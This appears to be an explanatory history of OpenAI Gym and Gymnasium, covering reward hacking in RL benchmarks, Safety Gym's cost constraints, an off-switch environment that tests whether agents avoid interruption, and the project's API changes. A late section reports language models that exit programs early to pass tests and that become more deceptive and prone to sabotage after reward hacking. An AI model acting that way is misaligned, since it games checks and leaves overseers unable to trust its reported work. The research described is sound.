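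The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, and this average was not typical of either the successful or the failed episodes. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Whether these exploits count as failures depends on the researcher's goal. The blinking blocks in Qbert are a problem for a researcher who wants an agent that plays the game well, but not for one who only wants the highest possible score. Preprocessing also affects which exploits are most rewarding. Many Atari researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left rewards unclipped and observed that their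 agents pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has collected many such cases in a public list, including the CoastRunners boat. The variety of cases shows that reward hacking isn't limited to one algorithm or game. But the list can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because people rarely report training runs in which nothing odd happened. The Qbert bug appeared in one of three training runs, and that network triggered it in about a quarter of its evaluation episodes, but those counts apply only to one algorithm on one game.

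### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four environments, trained agents on the proxies, and measured the results with a separate true reward. Only one of the environments, the Atari game Riverraid, ran on Gym. The others simulated road traffic, the response to COVID in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

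Some proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by giving their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition.

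| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
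| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third traffic case, the agent controls some of the cars on a ramp that joins a highway, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the highway traffic, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room. Average commuting time also went up because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

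A designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong with this reward. Checking beforehand that the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together would not usually help either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their cases, including some in which reward hacking occurred, although the ramp case was an exception.

The Riverraid results were more reassuring but still mixed. One proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, letting them survive without shooting. With the other Riverraid proxy, larger networks did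 no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

These results show that greater capability can make reward hacking worse, sometimes abruptly, but they do not give a general rate. Pan and colleagues designed the rewards to be faulty, so we can infer little from "five out of nine" about rewards that someone has tried to get right. Three of the four sudden changes also came from traffic simulations. In some cases, whether the behavior counts as reward hacking depends on which true reward they chose. In the glucose task, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which raised the expected cost of treatment, and a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer that result.

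Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They tested several detectors on five tasks, and each detector did at most slightly better than chance on at least one task.

### Separating costs from rewards

Gym once had a group of environments called "safety". OpenAI removed the group on 25 January 2018, along with the board games and two other groups, because it was not maintaining them. It encouraged users to set up new repositories for the removed environments.

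OffSwitchCartpole-v0 probably belonged to this group. In a notebook from December 2016, Möhn loads it with Gym's `make` command and describes it as one of several environments for assessing the safety of RL agents. *Q-learning for the OffSwitchCartPole-v0* (rmoehn, 2016), published a month earlier, is a script to accompany an upload to the Gym website. The physics is the same as in CartPole, but the environment interrupts the agent whenever the cart moves more than 1.0 unit to the right of centre, and the observation includes a signal that this has happened. Researchers can compare how long agents spend on each side of the track, with and without interruptions, to see whether they learn to avoid being interrupted.

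OpenAI returned to the subject in November 2019 with Safety Gym, a separate library of robot tasks that uses Gym's interface and was meant to help reduce accidents both during and after training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance, reckless driving is profitable when the fine is too low, and the car may learn nothing when it is too high. Safety Gym lets the designer set an acceptable number of collisions instead, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the agent meets that limit.

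Each environment therefore reports a cost as well as a reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept Gym's four return values and put the cost in the `info` dictionary. By default the cost is 1 on a step when the robot does something unsafe, such as hitting a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. With $r_t$ for the reward, $c_t$ for the cost and $d$ for the designer's limit, the agent's task is

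$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

A Lagrangian method can solve this by subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the excess cost from the reward. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 environments, with three random seeds each. Adding the Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut violations of the cost limit to 2.6% of ordinary PPO's level, but it also cut the reward to 24%. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed for problems with such limits, kept 78% of the reward but had 59% of the violations. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that respects it, so by their standard CPO did worse than PPO with the penalty, contrary to an earlier result.

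Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that the designer still has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong just as easily as the reward. Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks, for example, contain a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, so nothing in its training discourages it from doing so. They answer that costs, like rewards, can be learned from people's judgments, and that a prohibition such as "do not strike a human" is useful whatever the robot is building. This is a good argument for keeping reward and cost separate, but both still have to be specified correctly.

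Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which is based on Gymnasium, partly because the old library depended on a MuJoCo connection that had received no updates since 2021. They added new robots, multi-agent tasks and more realistic camera images, and tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. In one family of tasks, MuJoCo robots earn reward for moving fast but incur a cost based on their speed. Safety-Gymnasium's `step` returns the cost separately, for six values in all. A wrapper moves the cost back into `info` for code that expects the standard interface.

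### Language models in training environments

Language models have since hacked rewards in programming environments, where the reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that an OpenAI model had learned during training to exit a program before all the tests had run, and received credit for solving the task. As with the boat, training reinforced a way to earn an easily measured reward without doing the intended work. A programming agent has many more possible exploits than an Atari agent, which can only move a joystick and press a button. It may even be able to edit the tests. Learning to hack rewards can also change a model's behavior on other tasks, an effect that could not appear in an agent that can only play Qbert. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent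 Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave an Anthropic model information about such hacks and then trained it in programming environments where they worked. The model learned to use them, and it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other tests.

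## Neglect at OpenAI, the handover to volunteers, and Gymnasium

OpenAI removed Gym's safety and board-game environments in January 2018 for lack of maintenance, an early sign of neglect. According to the Farama Foundation's founding announcement (2022), OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the launch, and maintenance dwindled until it stopped in late 2020.

That account comes from the people who took over, but other developers' complaints from 2021 support it. Contributors had waited years for someone to review their changes. One known bug had been fixed in the code, but no release included the fix. Tristan Deleu, who had contributed to Gym, pointed out that its code for running several environments at once had no documentation. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 had therefore distrusted it, although Deleu considered it well tested. Gym often failed to install correctly.

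By then, OpenAI's researchers had other interests. In a 2022 podcast interview (transcript on Hugging Face), John Schulman said that GPT-3 had led him to work on making language models useful, because "solving RL benchmarks isn't the end of the story". GPT-3 came out in 2020, which fits the timing. But Schulman did not mention Gym, and one researcher's change of direction can't explain why OpenAI assigned nobody to a library with so many users.

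### The handover and the quarrel over wrappers

Farama dates the handover to early 2021, but the public announcement came on 27 July 2021, when Jordan Terry, posting on GitHub as jkterry1, wrote in *Plans for Future Maintenance of Gym*, "So OpenAI made me a maintainer of Gym". Terry may have had control for some months before announcing it, or Farama's date may be imprecise.

Terry had led the development of PettingZoo, a library similar to Gym but for tasks with several agents. Thirteen people had built it over about a year and released it in late 2020. OpenAI neither employed Terry nor paid for the work on Gym. Terry had no time to write new features or answer most questions, and asked contributors to describe their changes clearly enough to follow "at 2am when my brain is fried". The handover was also incomplete, and Terry lacked the permissions to turn on GitHub's discussion forum for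 the project when a user asked for it.

Developers welcomed the news, then objected to parts of the plan. Terry wanted to drop the Atari environments that show the agent the console's memory, saying "literally no one uses them". Deleu named a 2019 research project that had used them, and Terry agreed to keep the option.

The larger dispute was over wrappers. Terry had added a warning that Gym's preprocessing wrappers were deprecated and that users should switch to SuperSuit, a separate library from the PettingZoo developers. Existing code would still run. Terry argued that one set of wrappers could serve both Gym and PettingZoo, that SuperSuit's wrappers had version numbers, and that adding SuperSuit's features to Gym would take a lot of work and break existing wrappers.

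Deleu compared the two collections and found that Gym already had counterparts for most of SuperSuit's single-agent wrappers. SuperSuit lacked some standard Atari preprocessing, and its users would also have to install PettingZoo. Stable-Baselines3 developer araffin thought that smaller packages should depend on Gym, not the other way round, and urged Terry to go slowly after seeing so many changes in two days. The developer of CleanRL, another algorithm library, also wanted the wrappers to stay.

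Terry told Deleu that nobody else had raised major concerns, and planned to discuss the matter privately with other maintainers. araffin counted three objectors by then and asked for a public discussion. A comment by another user disappeared from the thread, and araffin, who had received it by email, saw nothing in it that justified deletion. On 29 July, two days after the announcement, Terry withdrew the SuperSuit plan and locked the thread.

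The objectors were right about where the wrappers belonged, and the project's maintainers eventually agreed. Gymnasium 1.0 has its own wrappers for delaying observations, converting their number format and repeating actions at random, three features that Deleu's comparison had found only in SuperSuit. Deleu also co-wrote the Gymnasium paper.

### Splitting `done` in two

In July 2021 Terry had ruled out major breaking changes. The volunteers made several anyway, and by version 0.26, in 2022, they were compulsory. The Farama Foundation's *v0.26.0 Release Notes* and its *Gym Migration Guide* give the new commands and the reasons for them:

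| Purpose | Gym 0.21 | Gym 0.26 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a step | `obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)` | `obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)` | `done` did not show why an episode had ended |
| Start an episode | `obs = env.reset()` | `obs, info = env.reset()` | Some tasks use `info` to list the legal actions, which the agent needs before its first step |
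| Set the random seed | `env.seed(42)` | `env.reset(seed=42)` | Some emulators accept a seed only at the start of an episode |
| Show the scene | `env.render(mode="human")` | `gym.make(name, render_mode="human")` | Some environments cannot change display mode once running |

The change to `step` matters most because it affects what agents learn. An episode terminates when the task reaches a final state, such as a fallen pole, and is truncated when something outside the task, usually a time limit, cuts it short. Either way, the user has to reset the environment.

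Many RL algorithms learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come from state $s$. They improve it by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to correct another. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the target for the previous state's value is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-\text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

where `terminated` counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A fallen pole can earn nothing more, so termination correctly removes the future from the target. After truncation, the agent could have gone on earning rewards, so the future should stay in. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the common mistake, which is to put `done` where `terminated` belongs.

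Suppose an agent can balance the CartPole pole indefinitely and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Its discounted return is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$. When the time limit stops an episode with the pole upright, the correct target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, which matches the existing estimate. The faulty target is $1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1$, as if the pole had fallen.

The agent can't learn to treat the last step as a special case, because the four numbers it observes do not include the time. A balanced pole at step 200 looks the same as one at step 50, but the faulty code gives them very different targets. If the value function assigns one value $V$ to all balanced states, and one step in 200 is the last, $V$ settles where

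$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \frac{199}{200}\,V$$

which is about 67 instead of 100. With version 1's limit of 500 steps, the result is about 83. Lowering every balanced state by the same amount may not change which push looks best, so an agent can still master CartPole with the wrong formula. The error is likely to do more harm in tasks where agents reach certain states only near the time limit, since those states will look worse than they are.

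A time limit can also be part of the task. If the goal is to score as many points as possible in exactly two minutes, the end of the two minutes is a termination, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. Gym's `TimeAwareObservation` wrapper adds the current step to the observation. Other cases depend on the designer's judgment. Farama gives a robot leaving its permitted area as an example of truncation, but in CartPole a cart leaving the track counts as termination because it has failed the task.

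### Why the maintainers broke old code

The old Gym did record the difference, in an entry called `TimeLimit.truncated` in the `info` dictionary. Few people knew to look for it because the documentation did not explain the issue. On 21 July 2022 the maintainers searched Google for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one of the top four results, the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents library, handled truncation correctly. Four tutorials are a small sample, but beginners were likely to copy from them.

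In its post on the new `step`, the Farama Foundation explains why it rejected less disruptive fixes. One proposal was to keep `done` but make it a special Boolean that also carried the reason the episode ended. Another was to make it an integer covering the four combinations of terminated and truncated. Under either proposal, old programs would have run without errors and kept making the same mistake. Now that `step` returns five values, Python code that unpacks only four fails with an error, so the programmer has to look at it.

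TensorFlow Agents had avoided the problem by returning a discount instead of `done`, and DeepMind's dm_env library does the same. The learning code multiplies the next state's value by this discount. The discount is zero after a termination but not after a truncation, so one formula covers both cases. A task designer can also vary the discount during an episode.

Farama objected that this change, too, would be backward compatible, making it hard to tell whether a tutorial was up to date. This objection seems weak because Python treats any non-zero number as true, so an old loop that received 0.99 in place of `done` would stop after one step, and its author would notice. Farama also objected that discounting belongs to the learning method, while Gym describes environments and doesn't prescribe how agents learn. Many researchers do treat the discount factor as a setting to tune. But in the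 formal definition that Duan and colleagues used, it is part of the task, so the case for returning it is reasonable too.

Breaking old code also didn't guarantee that programmers would fix it properly. A programmer can silence the error by adding `done = terminated or truncated` and leave the faulty formula unchanged. Farama's migration guide lists that line as a simple option that "works for many cases", alongside a better one that keeps the two values separate. The release notes had promised a fuller explanation soon, but it did not appear until 27 October 2023, more than a year later, according to the Farama Foundation's *Blog*.

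### A fork under a nonprofit

On 25 October 2022 the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation and moved their work on Gym to a fork called Gymnasium. By Farama's figures, Gym had more than 43 million installs, more than 32,000 GitHub projects using it, and more than 4,500 citations on Google Scholar. Farama called it by far the most used RL library in the world.

Farama argued that software that a whole field depends on should not belong to one person or company, since maintenance stops when the person quits or burns out, or the company goes out of business. It wanted to hold RL libraries as the Linux and Apache foundations hold other open-source projects. It had already taken on several besides Gymnasium and PettingZoo, including Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, and MiniWoB++, a set of web-browsing tasks.

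Farama warned in the announcement that forks of an environment are undesirable because researchers need to use exactly the same version. It justified this fork by saying that, as far as it understood, OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so two competing libraries would not divide the field. The fork also gave the volunteers permissions they had lacked in OpenAI's repository.

A program that worked with the latest Gym, version 0.26.2, needed only `import gymnasium as gym` in place of `import gym` to use Gymnasium 0.26.2, which was otherwise identical. The Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL developers, who had opposed the SuperSuit plan, agreed to move to Gymnasium. Gym's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, now carries a notice that Gym will receive no more updates. People with programs written for Gym 0.21 had to adapt them to all the changes in the table above, though Farama's Shimmy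 library lets them load old environments unchanged.

### Gymnasium 1.0 and later versions

Gymnasium 1.0, released on 8 October 2024, mostly changed how researchers use vector environments, which collect experience faster by running many copies of an environment at once. Earlier versions treated a vector environment as a kind of ordinary environment, although its `step` returns arrays of rewards and episode endings instead of single values. A wrapper written for a single environment might therefore accept a vector environment and then fail. Version 1.0 separated the two types and gave each its own wrappers.

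It also let programmers write a vector version of a task. Gymnasium's vector version of CartPole runs thousands of times faster than the standard method, which steps through separate copies of the environment. In 2022 Farama hoped to rewrite all the built-in environments for GPUs and similar hardware. Two years later, CartPole was still the only one with a built-in vector version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

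Gymnasium also added functional environments, which suit planning algorithms. An ordinary environment keeps its state hidden and changes it with every `step`, so an agent can't easily try two actions from the same position. A functional environment has separate functions for the starting state, the next state, the observation, the reward and termination. The user passes in a state and an action, gets back a new state, and can still try another action from the old one.

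How to reset a vector environment was harder to settle. Suppose three copies of CartPole are running and one drops its pole at step 14. The other two shouldn't have to wait, so the software resets the failed copy automatically. Gym did this within the same step, returning the first observation of the new episode and putting the last observation of the old one in `info`. A program that didn't check `info` would treat the new episode's start as the result of the old episode's last action. After a truncation, it would also bootstrap from the wrong state, even if it handled `terminated` correctly.

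Version 1.0 returned the true last observation and delayed the reset until the next step, ignoring the agent's action on that step. Programs no longer had to search `info`, but they now had to discard one meaningless transition between episodes. Some users wanted the old behaviour back. Towers and colleagues had intended version 1.0 to be the last breaking change for the foreseeable future, but version 1.1, released in February 2025, offered three modes: reset on the same step, reset on the next step, or no automatic reset.

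Much of the work in later releases is upkeep. In June 2025, version 1.2 moved the MuJoCo v2 and v3 robot tasks to a separate package because they depended on unmaintained code that connected them to the physics engine and prevented Gymnasium from supporting Python 3.13. Repeating an experiment on Humanoid-v3 now requires that package. Version 1.2 also gave Taxi an optional rainy mode, which did not work as documented. Version 1.3, released on 22 April 2026, fixed the mode and raised the task's version number to v4, as the original versioning rule requires.

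Version 1.3 also fixed a reward-rescaling wrapper whose vector form had behaved differently from the ordinary one. Before the fix, two researchers could have applied what looked like the same preprocessing to the same task but trained their agents on different rewards. Task version numbers would not have revealed the difference, because the fault was in a wrapper. SuperSuit's versioned wrappers were meant for such cases, so Terry had a point in 2021, even if moving the wrappers out of Gym was the wrong way to act on it.

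### Users and money

In May 2026 the Farama Foundation reported 431 million installations of its libraries, 835 contributors and 35,077 repositories that use its tools. The installation count is ten times Gym's figure from 2022, but it covers all of Farama's libraries, and installations are a poor measure of the number of users because automated tests reinstall the same package repeatedly. The repository count is only slightly higher than the 32,000 projects that used Gym in 2022. The two counts may cover largely different projects, since many older ones never switched from Gym.

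Farama's funding has grown less visibly than the use of its software. In its founding announcement, Farama said that volunteers had done all the work so far and asked for donations to employ its main developers full time. Its *Donations* page offers public recognition to donors of $10,000 or more, and priority help with bugs from $50,000. Nine sponsors had contributed on GitHub by June 2024, and in the November 2025 release notes Farama thanked a company, Wispr, for its support. Twelve core members lead the organisation, which still asks for money for full-time engineering on its *About* page. The nonprofit structure means the project no longer depends on a single owner staying interested, but it does depend on a small group finding the time to run it.

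### Tasks for language models

RL for language models needs a different kind of environment. In the 2022 interview, Schulman explained that designers of RL benchmarks usually write the reward as code, but a language model's answer often needs a person to judge it. The usual training task was also very short. The model received a prompt, wrote a response and got a reward. In Gym's terms, `reset` would supply the prompt and a single `step` would end the episode, so the loop of repeated steps would be unnecessary.

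WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to answer questions with a web browser, was closer to the original pattern. It issued commands to search, follow links, quote passages and stop browsing, then wrote its answer. Schulman's team treated the whole sequence as one episode. OpenAI had tried to train agents to use web browsers years earlier, but those agents had to work from the pixels on the screen, and the team gave up. Language models made the idea practical because they could read the page as text.

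*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) borrows Gym's name for a library of more than 100 reasoning tasks in subjects such as algebra, logic and geometry, with rewards that need no human judge. Researchers can generate new problems at whatever difficulty they choose, much as they could with Gym's algorithmic tasks in 2016.

A puzzle with one answer still needs only one step. In a programming task, a model runs code, reads the error message and tries again, so there is a full sequence of observations and actions, and the reward may come only at the end. The task's designer also has to decide whether running out of time counts as termination or truncation.
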